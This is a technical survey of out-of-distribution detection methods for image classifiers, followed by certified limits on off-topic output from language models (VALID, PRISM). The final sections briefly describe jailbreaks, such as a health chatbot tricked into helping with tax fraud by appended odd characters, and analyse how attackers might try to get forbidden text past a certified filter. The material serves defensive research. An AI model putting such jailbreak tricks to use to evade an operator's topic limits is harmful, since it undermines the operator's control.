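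*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2026) reports matching results for two vision transformers. On OOD images similar to ImageNet's, SCALE had an AUROC of 0.562 with ViT-B/16, while softmax confidence had 0.686. With Swin-B, the figures were 0.615 and 0.698.

### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana's alternative, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), replaces activations according to their rank instead of using r. It first sorts each ID image's activations by size and averages them across images at each rank to get a reference profile. For a new image, it replaces the largest activation with the largest reference value, the second-largest with the second-largest, and so on. With a reference profile of (3, 1, 0), the activations (2, 9, 1) become (1, 3, 0). The energy score is then computed from the new values.

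SCALE uses differences in how concentrated the activations are. RAS does nearly the opposite, erasing those differences and keeping only the order of the units. It works with negative activations because sorting doesn't depend on sign. It has no percentile to tune, needs only unlabelled ID images, and added about 6% to the running time in one test.

RAS seems to help mainly by making scores less variable. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the gap between the average ID and OOD energies shrank slightly, from 4.85 to 4.39, but the standard deviation of the ID energies fell from 4.38 to 3.12. But with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, RAS raised the average AUROC by only 0.002, and it lowered the AUROC on house numbers by 0.03.

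RAS has no detection guarantee either. It gives two images the same score whenever their activations rank in the same order, however much the activations differ in size. It therefore cannot distinguish an OOD image from an ID image with the same order.

### AdaSCALE

Regmi keeps the factor r but lets the percentile vary from image to image. AdaSCALE slightly changes 5% of the image's pixel values, choosing those with the least influence on the prediction, and measures how far the strongest 1% of activations move. They tend to move more for OOD images. After a correction that stops this signal from dominating, AdaSCALE computes F, the share of ID validation images whose value is no higher than the new image's. The percentile is then

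p = p_min + (1 − F) × (p_max − p_min).

With limits of 60 and 80, an image that looks very stable (F = 0) gets the 80th percentile and an unstable one (F = 1) gets the 60th. For the spread-out vector, lowering the percentile from 80 to 60 increases the upper group from two activations to four and reduces r from 2.33 to 1.4. Ten ID validation images were enough for good results on ResNet-50.

Across eight networks trained on ImageNet, at a 5% false-alarm rate, AdaSCALE missed 61% of OOD images similar to the training data and 30% of less similar ones. SCALE missed 77% and 51%. AdaSCALE's extra steps made it take nearly three times as long as SCALE, or about 1.6 times as long when it chose the pixels at random. The evidence for the method is experimental, and no theorem establishes that OOD activations must be less stable, although Regmi describes it as putting scaling on "a more principled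 footing".

Guglielmo and Masana compared the methods on the same networks. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the OOD collections in each set-up. The AdaSCALE results are for the version that scales activations.

| ID data | Network | Energy | SCALE | AdaSCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.900 | 0.852 | 0.867 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.821 |
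| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 0.875 | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.895 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.840 | 0.904 | 0.916 | 0.866 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.768 | 0.591 | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | 0.594 | 0.652 | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 0.724 | 0.686 | 0.824 | 0.815 |

Only the networks in the first four rows have rectified activations. SCALE does well on three of these and poorly on all the others. AdaSCALE usually has a higher AUROC than RAS, but at a 5% false-alarm rate RAS missed the fewest OOD images in six of the eight set-ups that Guglielmo and Masana tested. On the vision transformer, RAS still missed 55% of OOD images, AdaSCALE 57% and SCALE 90%.

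### Repairing the factor for transformers

A simple fix is to remove negative activations before computing r. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sets them to zero and derives a similar factor from the last hidden layer, but applies it to the logits. Kim and colleagues instead take absolute values, so that strongly negative activations count as strong.

If we subtract each made-up vector's average from its activations, as layer normalization would, the original formula gives r = 0 for both vectors. Using absolute values in the formula gives r = 2.75 for the spread-out vector and 2.07 for the concentrated one, which restores the intended order. On ViT-B/16, absolute values raised SCALE's AUROC from 0.683 to 0.816, while setting negative activations to zero raised it to 0.787.

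Kim and colleagues then reduce r when many activations lower the predicted class's logit. If the contributions to this logit are 6, 2 and −2, the negative share is 2/10, and they subtract a multiple of this share from r. On ViT-B/16, their method reached an AUROC of 0.829, only modestly better than the 0.806 of softmax confidence. On ResNet-50, it reached 0.907, compared with 0.812 for softmax confidence. Scaling therefore still helps much more on the kind of network Xu and colleagues designed it for.

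The rectified-Gaussian analysis does not apply to the repaired factor. If activations follow a Gaussian centred on zero, changing its standard deviation multiplies them all by the same amount and leaves the ratio r unchanged, so ID and OOD data would have the same typical r. Any useful signal must come from departures from the Gaussian shape. Kim and colleagues found that OOD images produced more extreme values on both sides of zero in several networks, but this is an observation about those networks and datasets. On DeiT3-B, another vision transformer, using absolute values appeared to make r worse at separating ID and OOD images.

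All these experiments used image classifiers. Language models such as Llama also pass both positive and negative numbers to their last layer, so the original SCALE formula has the same defect with them. An engineer could compute the absolute-value version for each token, but would then have to combine the scores over a whole text, and neither the analysis nor the image benchmarks cover that step. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, ASH did only slightly better than chance on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, which is not encouraging.

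## Certified limits on a classifier's confidence

SCALE and its successors change how a detector ranks inputs but put no limit on the score of any OOD input. Another line of work, mostly from the University of Tübingen, proves such limits for softmax confidence. It started from a negative result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which proves that classifiers with rectified linear unit (ReLU) activations become arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction.

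### Why confidence grows far from the data

Suppose a classifier receives a single number x and must separate class A, clustered around 0, from class B, clustered around 2. Its logit for A is always 0, and its logit for B is

z_B = 2 × max(0, x) − max(0, x − 2) − 2.

| x | z_B | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −2 | A | 0.88 |
| 0 | −2 | A | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | B | 0.88 |
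| 10 | 10 | B | 0.99995 |
| 100 | 100 | B | practically 1 |

The confidences are sensible near the training data. When x is above 2, however, z_B equals x, so the confidence in B keeps rising as the input moves away from all the training data.

The general proof works the same way. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. A straight path outward from the origin can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one of them, where each logit changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing logit then exceeds the others by an ever larger margin, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

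The exception is a region where two logits change at exactly the same rate, as they do when x is below 0 in the example. The theorem assumes that no such region exists, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network. The exception helps little in the example, because the confidence stays at 0.88 however far x falls.

Dividing the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect. The energy score has the same problem in the example because it is always at least z_B.

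The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks but not transformers such as GPT-2. Layer normalization limits the length of the vector that reaches GPT-2's last layer, so the logits can't grow without bound. Text also consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an input can't be moved indefinitely far in one direction. A language model can still be overconfident, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

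Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to images either, because pixel values have limits. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect matters anyway by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 8.1. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but when they cut the values back to that range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

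Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), which searches for the most confident prediction near each noise image and trains the network to lower it. With ACET, the share of overconfident predictions on the cut-back images fell to 3.4%. When the images were not cut back, scaling them by a median factor of 45 still produced 99.9% confidence. They concluded that only a different architecture could remove the problem.

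### CCU: adding a density for everything else

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the architecture by attaching two density models to an ordinary classifier. In their method, CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), the probability of class y is

w(x) × softmax_y(x) + (1 − w(x)) × 1/K,

where K is the number of classes and

w(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ × p_out(x)].

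Here p_in and p_out are estimated densities for ID and OOD images, and λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to ID items, set to 1. As w falls from near 1 to near 0, the output shifts from the classifier's own prediction to nearly equal probabilities for all classes.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Meinke and Hein fitted p_out to 80 Million Tiny Images as a stand-in for all natural images. They required every Gaussian in p_out to be at least twice as wide as the widest one in p_in. Wider Gaussians fall off more slowly, so p_out is much larger than p_in far from the data, and the confidence there approaches 1/K.

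In the one-dimensional example, let p_in be a Gaussian centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and let p_out be a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2. At x = 5, w is only 0.005, so the confidence in B falls from 0.993 to 0.502. The drawback is that the repair also lowers confidence near the data, from 0.88 to 0.72 at x = 2, in the middle of class B, where w is 0.58.

This guarantee doesn't require accurate densities, which matters because the likelihoods of generative models can be badly misleading. It depends only on how quickly Gaussians of different widths fall off. Meinke and Hein avoided normalizing flows and VAEs because nobody could control those models' densities far from the data.

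CCU also provides a certificate for a ball of inputs around a given point. It uses the shortest distance from any input in the ball to each ID Gaussian's centre and the longest distance to each OOD Gaussian's centre. These distances give an upper limit on w, and therefore on the confidence, for every input in the ball.

To test CCU's guarantee, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence was certain to stay at or below 1.1/K, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched the same balls for images on which other detectors failed. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, plain softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.968 against ordinary uniform noise and 0.000 against the images from the search. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give all classes equal probability on a large collection of OOD images, fell from 0.988 to 0.000,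 while CCU stayed at 1.000. CCU's test error was close to an ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 (5.8% against 5.6%), but the difference was larger on CIFAR-100 (25.9% against 23.3%).

Uniform noise is about the easiest OOD data to detect. A mixture of 100 Gaussians is too crude to separate photographs of ten kinds of object from those of other objects, so the certificate is of little use for OOD data close to the ID data.

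### Interval bound propagation

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) wanted certificates around real photographs. They considered a box around each photograph, containing every image whose pixel values are all within ε of the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Interval bound propagation, an existing technique, carries such a box through a network one layer at a time.

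Take two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.3, and let ε = 0.1. The first pixel then lies in [0.4, 0.6] and the second in [0.2, 0.4]. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes

2 × (first pixel) − 3 × (second pixel) + 0.1.

The neuron's value is largest when the first pixel is at its highest and the second is at its lowest, because the second has a negative weight: 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. Its smallest value is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3. The rectifier replaces negative values with zero, so the interval [−0.3, 0.7] becomes [0, 0.7]. The next layer starts from this interval, and the calculation repeats for each layer up to the logits.

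The result is always valid but can be much too wide. For example, if a later unit subtracts this unit's output from an identical copy, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and gives [−0.7, 0.7]. This extra width accumulates over many layers, and for an ordinary network the final intervals are usually too wide to be useful. The technique works much better when the network is trained to keep the intervals narrow.

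### GOOD: certificates around photographs

The method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), applies interval bounds to the differences between logits. If U(k, l) is an upper bound on how far logit k can exceed logit l anywhere in the box, the confidence in the box is at most

max over k of 1 / [exp(−U(k, 1)) + … + exp(−U(k, K))],

where U(k, k) = 0. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9/e), or 0.23. In one of their examples, a chimpanzee from CIFAR-100 had a certified confidence of less than 22.7% under a CIFAR-10 classifier at ε = 0.01.

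During training, GOOD minimises the ordinary classification loss on ID images together with a bound on the logit differences over boxes around OOD images. The OOD images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding those also in the CIFAR datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on OOD collections not used in training.

The table gives three AUROCs for each test. The clean AUROC uses the OOD images unchanged. The attacked AUROC uses OOD images that a search has changed, each within its box, to raise the confidence. The guaranteed AUROC uses the certified upper limit on each OOD image's confidence. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the attacked and guaranteed values.

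| ID data | ε | OOD data | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, GOOD | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Clothing | 99.4% | 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Letters | 99.4% | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

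People can easily tell SVHN's house numbers from animals and vehicles, but attacks reduced outlier exposure's AUROC on this task to 0.625. GOOD had a proven minimum AUROC of 0.981 and lost no accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker. The guaranteed AUROC is 0.423, even though the box is tiny (0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps of brightness). A detector that assigned scores at random would have a higher guaranteed AUROC of 0.5, because it ignores the image and no change to the pixels could lower its AUROC.

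The CIFAR-10 row also involves a compromise between guaranteed and clean AUROC. The OOD training set still contained pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes, so lowering confidence around every OOD image also lowered it on ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case loss only to the 80% of OOD images in each batch with the lowest bounds. Applying it to every OOD image raised the guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 to 0.542 but cut the clean AUROC to 0.700. Applying it to none gave a clean AUROC of 0.929 but no guarantee.

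On these boxes, CCU had a guaranteed AUROC of zero in every test, even against uniform noise. A guarantee of zero doesn't mean that an attacker could fool CCU, and attacks on the noise images all failed. CCU's certificate uses a different distance measure, and converting it to pixel boxes leaves no useful guarantee. ACET also scored zero, because its training doesn't keep the intervals narrow. Interval bounds gave ACET a non-zero guarantee only when ε was reduced to a millionth.

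### Certified for which inputs?

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf et al., 2020), the first reviewer found the paper's phrase "worst case OOD detection" misleading. The phrase suggests a guarantee for arbitrary OOD data, but the bound holds only within boxes around specific OOD examples. The reviewer noted that, in principle, the method might give no extra protection on a new OOD dataset.

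In reply, they accepted that the phrase was ambiguous and proposed "adversarially robust OOD detection" instead. They also agreed that the success on new datasets was an empirical observation that nobody could prove, and added that the same is true of certified robustness on ID data. The reviewer raised the score from 5 to 8 but remained concerned that OOD images encountered in use may come from a different distribution than those in training, whereas new ID images come from the same distribution as the training images.

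Anyone who has an OOD photograph can compute the limit for its box, but for a kind of image that nobody thought to test, the limit might be close to 1. The guarantee is therefore a worst case over small changes to each image and only an average over the images in a chosen collection.

The second reviewer suggested that ε could be much larger for OOD images than in certificates for ID images, because an OOD image should remain OOD even under changes far larger than imperceptible ones. Retraining the SVHN model with ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) raised its guaranteed AUROC at that ε from about 0.4 to at least 0.96 on three collections of photographs. On CIFAR-10, the larger ε improved results on some collections and worsened them on others.

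### ProoD: certifying a separate discriminator

The NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked for a clear statement of GOOD's limitations, including the difficulty of training deeper models. Deeper models are harder to train because the intervals widen with every layer. GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 matched that of an ordinary network only because both were shallow. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) retrained GOOD and got 87.4% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

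Their own method, ProoD, leaves the classifier alone and certifies a second, smaller network. This discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that an image is ID, and the probability of class y becomes

q(x) × softmax_y(x) + (1 − q(x)) × 1/K.

The formula is the same as CCU's, with a neural network in place of the Gaussian mixtures. Since a softmax probability can't exceed 1, the confidence anywhere in a box is at most

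q_max + (1 − q_max)/K,

where q_max is the certified upper limit on q in that box. With 10 classes and q_max = 0.2, the confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if an attacker has made the classifier completely certain. The classifier can therefore have any architecture and needs no certificate of its own.

Meinke and colleagues first train the discriminator, a five-layer convolutional network, using interval bounds around the OOD images. They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier by outlier exposure on the combined formula. On unaltered OOD images, the classifier's own confidence is usually low, and the discriminator's limit matters mainly under attack.

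ProoD also keeps confidence from growing far from the data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the rectified activations that feed it can't be negative. If any of these activations keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, the discriminator's output falls without limit, so q approaches 0 and the confidence approaches 1/K. The theorem requires at least one activation to keep growing, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

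The table gives results for ε = 0.01. Restricted ImageNet contains nine groups of animals.

| ID data | OOD data | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, ProoD | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 77.2% | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.3% | 97.3% | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
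| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 96.3% | 97.3% | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

The loss in accuracy has almost disappeared, and clean detection is about as good as with outlier exposure. But the guarantees are modest on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 they are far below the 0.5 that random scores would give. The values under attack are close to the guaranteed ones, so the guarantees are low because the networks are easy to fool, and better bounds would hardly help.

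The certified limits are weak partly because Meinke and colleagues add a constant to the discriminator's output before it becomes a probability. They do this because the discriminator's training treats ID and OOD images as equally common, which makes q rather low for all images and harms clean detection. For CIFAR-10 the constant was 3, which multiplies the odds of being ID by e³, or about 20. A certified probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, then becomes 0.83, and the limit on confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

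A limit of 0.85 guarantees detection only if the threshold is at least that high, and such a threshold may reject many ID images. Meinke and colleagues report that no method at the time, including ProoD, could give a useful certified bound on the share of attacked OOD images that pass when 95% of ID images pass. None of the three methods protects ID images, so an attacker might still cause false alarms by altering them.

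The case for certificates is nevertheless strong, because defences without them have a poor record. Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET and a similar method, ATOM, and attacked them with a varied set of searches. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.993 to 0.046 for ACET and from 0.944 to 0.241 for ATOM. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of certificate, based on smoothing, which works with many noisy copies of an input instead of intervals. A diffusion model cleans the copies first.

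### From pixel boxes to text

Unlike a pixel, a word can't change by 0.01, so the closest counterpart of a pixel box in text is a list of permitted substitutes for each word, such as its synonyms. With five substitutes for each word of a 100-word text, the set of possible texts has 6^100, or about 10^78, members. Another counterpart is a box around the vectors that represent the tokens. Interval methods can handle such a box, but nearly all the points in it correspond to no text. Neither set includes texts with extra or missing words.

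Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer. Suppose a position attends to two tokens whose scores can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and both tokens have the value 5. The attention weights add up to 1, so the output is always 5. But each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88, and interval arithmetic that doesn't account for their sum gives an output between 1.2 and 8.8.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) analyzes what such bounds can achieve for a single attention head, one of the units that compute these weighted averages in parallel. A token's score is a product of two vectors, the query from the attending position and the key from the token it attends to. If both can vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard with as few as two tokens, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

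Lists of substitutes are easier. With the query fixed, a head's output, measured along one direction, is

Σ exp(s_j) h_j / Σ exp(s_j),

where s_j is the score of token j and h_j its value. This exceeds a number v exactly when Σ exp(s_j)(h_j − v) is positive. Each term depends on only one token, so we can choose the worst substitute for each position separately. For the 100-word text, this takes 600 evaluations for each v instead of 10^78. If the query also has a list of substitutes, we can repeat the calculation for each of them.

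This exact method applies directly to word substitutions only in a model's first layer. Later layers receive vectors that mix information from several words, so changing one word can change many vectors.

For the general case, Ataei gives a certificate whose error bound shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. On the heads of GPT-2 small, this bound was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than the one from linear bound propagation, a refinement of the interval method. But each certificate covers only the contribution of one of the model's 144 heads, spread over 12 layers, to a quantity such as the difference between two logits, and does not limit the confidence of the whole model. GPT-2 small is also tiny by current standards.

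ProoD's design may offer a way around this, because only the discriminator needs a certificate. For a transformer that sorts texts into a few classes, a small certified discriminator could limit the confidence without any bounds on attention. The same formula would work badly for a model that writes text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the fallback for unfamiliar inputs would give every token a probability of 1/50,000, and the model would produce gibberish. Certificates on generated text use a guide model as the fallback, and they limit the probability of unwanted outputs rather than the confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

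## Certified limits on a language model's off-topic output

The certificates for image classifiers cover small changes to a particular input. A certificate for a language model that should stay on one topic can cover every possible prompt, because it limits the probability of particular outputs. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) call this domain certification in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*. In their example, a health service's chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters to the request. Attackers keep finding new tricks of this kind, known as jailbreaks, so a defence that works against the known ones may not last.

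### Two certificates

Emde and colleagues sort all possible texts into three groups. Permitted texts belong to the chatbot's topic. Forbidden texts are off-topic and either tempting to an attacker or harmful, such as instructions for tax fraud. The rest are off-topic but harmless, such as a reply that repeats "The sky is blue", and need no certificate. The operator defines these groups. For example, an operator who doesn't want to pay to generate poetry could forbid love poems, even though they do no harm.

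An atomic certificate concerns a single text y. It is a number ε_y such that

(probability that the model outputs y in response to x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

A domain certificate is a single number ε that limits the probability of each forbidden text for every prompt. Nobody can list all the forbidden texts, so Emde and colleagues compute a separate limit, called an atomic certificate, for each text in a finite collection and take the largest. The resulting ε is proven for that collection but is only an estimate for other forbidden texts.

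### How VALID works

Their algorithm, VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal), adapts a 2023 method for preventing copyright violations. It needs a large model L, which writes the replies, and a guide model G, a much smaller language model trained only on permitted text. Given a prompt x, it proceeds as follows:

1. The large model writes a reply y of N tokens.
2. VALID computes L(y|x), the probability that the large model writes y in response to x, and G(y), the probability that the guide writes y without any prompt.
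3. It returns y if log₂[L(y|x)/G(y)] ≤ kN, where k is a threshold set by the operator.
4. Otherwise it tries again, and after T rejected replies it abstains.

With k = 3, VALID accepts a reply if the large model's probability per token is, on average, at most eight times the guide's. If the large model gives every token a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives each one 0.05, the ratio is 2 and VALID accepts the reply. If the guide gives each token only 0.01, the ratio is 10 and VALID rejects the reply. This is a likelihood-ratio test that uses the guide as a model of the ID data and the large model as a model of everything else.

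The threshold grows with N because the ratio grows with length even for permitted text. In the first case, the ratio is 2^10 after ten tokens and 2^100 after a hundred, so a fixed threshold would reject every reply past a certain length.

### Why the bound holds for every prompt

Let M be the whole system, including the test. If y fails the test for prompt x, M never returns y in response to x, so its probability is zero. If y passes, rearranging the test gives

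L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

M can return y in a given round only if it reaches that round and the large model then writes y, which has a probability of at most L(y|x). There are at most T rounds, so

M(y|x) ≤ T × L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side because the guide never receives it. The derivation does not depend on either model's architecture, so it holds for transformers, recurrent networks or a table of word counts. It does require L(y|x) to be the actual probability that the system samples y given x. An engineer who changes the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are, must therefore compute L(y|x) at the new temperature.

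Under the bound, an attacker who wants to get a particular forbidden text past VALID has to find a prompt that makes the text less likely under the model L. Suppose VALID rejects "The cow drinks milk" as a reply to "What does a cow drink?". Telling the model to repeat the sentence makes it more likely under L, so VALID rejects it again. Asking which animal drinks milk may get the sentence accepted, but only because the model is then unlikely to write it.

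Two examples with k = 3 and T = 1 show how much the bound depends on the text. If the guide gives the tokens of a 50-token reply a geometric average probability of 1/256, then G(y) = 2^−400 and the bound is 2^(150 − 400) = 2^−250, or about 5 × 10^−76. For a five-token reply with an average of 1/16, G(y) = 2^−20 and the bound is 2^(15 − 20) = 2^−5, or about 3%. The bound shrinks with length whenever this average is below 2^−k, here 1/8. When the average is higher, the formula gives a number above 1 (for T = 1), which sets no limit. That is appropriate for permitted text, which the system should be free to write.

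### Certificates and refusals in the experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three topics.

| Permitted topic | Large model | Guide's parameters | Forbidden texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2b | 34 million | Film reviews, the Bible and other texts |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2b | 109 million | Other newsgroups and the texts above |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Answers to general-knowledge questions (SQuAD) |

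They first set k so that VALID rejected 10% of permitted texts. On all three topics, 95% of the forbidden texts then had an atomic certificate below 10^−10. On the medical topic, they compared each certificate with the large model's own probability of giving that text in response to its ordinary question. The certificate was at least two million times smaller for 99% of the forbidden texts, and about 10^24 times smaller for the median text.

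The domain certificate is harder to achieve because it depends on the worst text in the collection. As a detector, VALID did best on the medical topic at k = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of forbidden texts and only 1% of permitted ones. Bringing the certified limit for every forbidden text below 10^−5 required lowering k until VALID rejected 15% of permitted answers.

Increasing the number of attempts T from 1 to 5 roughly halved the rejections of permitted answers over much of the range of k, while making the bound only five times larger. The reduction would have been greater if each attempt had an independent 15% chance of rejection, because at least one of five attempts would almost always succeed. The rejections therefore probably concentrate on certain questions.

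PubMedQA is also a benchmark of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research. Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% without a certificate. With a certificate, a question counts as correct only if the model picks the right answer and VALID also accepts the benchmark's longer written answer. The score fell to 66.7% at ε = 10^−5 and 47.7% at ε = 10^−10.

Emde and colleagues excluded forbidden texts of fewer than ten tokens from the medical test. They considered these texts ambiguous, since "10 million people every year" could be about a disease, and they note that chatbots rarely reply so briefly. The exclusion is reasonable in a test of detection, but it also removes the texts for which the certificate is weakest.

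### PRISM: starting from a pretrained guide

In Emde and colleagues' tests, enlarging the guide improved the certificates only up to a point. Guides with 60 and 184 million parameters gave similar certificates, and both did better than a guide with 27 million. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training the guide from scratch. Specialised topics often provide little text, so the guide may learn a topic's style and terminology but little of its content. More training data did not clearly help either. In one of the paper's tests, a VALID guide trained on 20,000 medical items had an AUROC of 0.995, and one trained on 200,000 had 0.990.

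Their method, PRISM, starts from Llama-3.2-1B, which was pretrained on a wide range of text. Without further training, this model makes a very poor guide, with an AUROC of 0.286 on the same test, because it also assigns high probability to off-topic text. PRISM therefore fine-tunes it on 20,000 medical texts and 20,000 non-medical ones. VALID's guide needs no forbidden examples, but Zhang and colleagues argue that non-medical text is easy to collect.

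They tried four kinds of fine-tuning:

- PRISM-GA (gradient ascent) raises the log-probability of permitted texts and lowers that of forbidden ones.
- PRISM-NPO (negative preference optimization) does the same but discourages the guide from moving too far from its original version.
- PRISM-DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of texts and teaches the guide to prefer the permitted one.
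- PRISM-BC (binary classification) gives the guide a new output layer that produces a single score for the whole text.

The table compares them with the published VALID guide. LMSYS is a collection of real chatbot conversations. Zhang and colleagues removed the medical ones. None of the guides were trained on LMSYS.

| Guide | AUROC, LMSYS | PubMedQA score at ε = 10^−5 | PubMedQA score at ε = 10^−10 |
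|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 0.970 | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 0.996 | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 0.990 | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 0.989 | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 0.999 | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The model scored 72.5% without a certificate, so PRISM-BC barely lowered its score. The differences in AUROC are small, but a few badly scored texts can ruin a domain certificate even though they hardly affect AUROC. On LMSYS, VALID had to reject more than half of the permitted answers to achieve any ε below 1. PRISM-GA and PRISM-BC did so while rejecting fewer than 20%.

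VALID's 31.8% is less than half of the 66.7% that Emde and colleagues reported at the same ε, probably because the two groups used different collections of forbidden texts. Emde and colleagues drew theirs only from SQuAD, whereas Zhang and colleagues' main collection also includes chatbot conversations. An ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which collection it applies to.

### What the guide treats as on-topic

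The system's topic is whatever text the guide assigns high probability, which may differ from what the operator intended. Emde and colleagues also tested the PubMedQA guide on medical exam questions from MMLU. The score fell from 37.1% at ε = 1, which imposes no limit, to 14.1% at ε = 10^−10. Although the questions were medical, many of the answers were so unlike PubMedQA's that the guide gave them low probability.

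Off-topic text can also resemble the permitted topic. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 100 maths problems disguised as medical stories, such as dosage calculations. The VALID guide rejected 86% of these problems but also 17% of genuine medical texts, while PRISM-BC separated the two groups perfectly.

Neither method considers whether a reply suits its prompt. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, for which "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about filing tax reports but would also pass as an answer to "How often should I shower?" They suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would give the guide more information.

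A false answer on the permitted topic is harder to stop than an off-topic one. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide usually can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reversing the correct answers in PubMedQA and having Llama-3-8B-Instruct write convincing explanations for the wrong answers. The VALID guide had an AUROC of 0.801, compared with 0.841 for the pretrained model without fine-tuning and 0.924 for PRISM-BC.

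Writing style may explain part of PRISM-BC's result. About two thirds of its forbidden training texts came from chatbots, including a Llama model, while its permitted texts came from PubMedQA. It could therefore have learned to reject text that sounds like a chatbot's. It rejected 0.1% of PubMedQA's answers but 8.6% of the answers Llama wrote to the same questions. The VALID guide's rejection rate also rose, from 2.7% to 9.4%, so the evidence is not conclusive. Recognising a topic is also not enough to identify false statements as invalid outputs.

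### Each text is unlikely, but the total may not be

An operator wants to know how often the system will produce any forbidden text, but a domain certificate only limits how often it will produce each one. Emde and colleagues point out that adding up these individual limits, called atomic certificates, would bound the total, but that there are far too many forbidden texts to add up.

In the paper's example, a system answers ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and its operator can tolerate one forbidden response from a test collection each year. The paper recommends ε ≈ 10^−9, which limits each text to about 0.3 appearances a year. But if the collection contains 1,000 texts, the certificate allows up to 315 forbidden responses a year in total.

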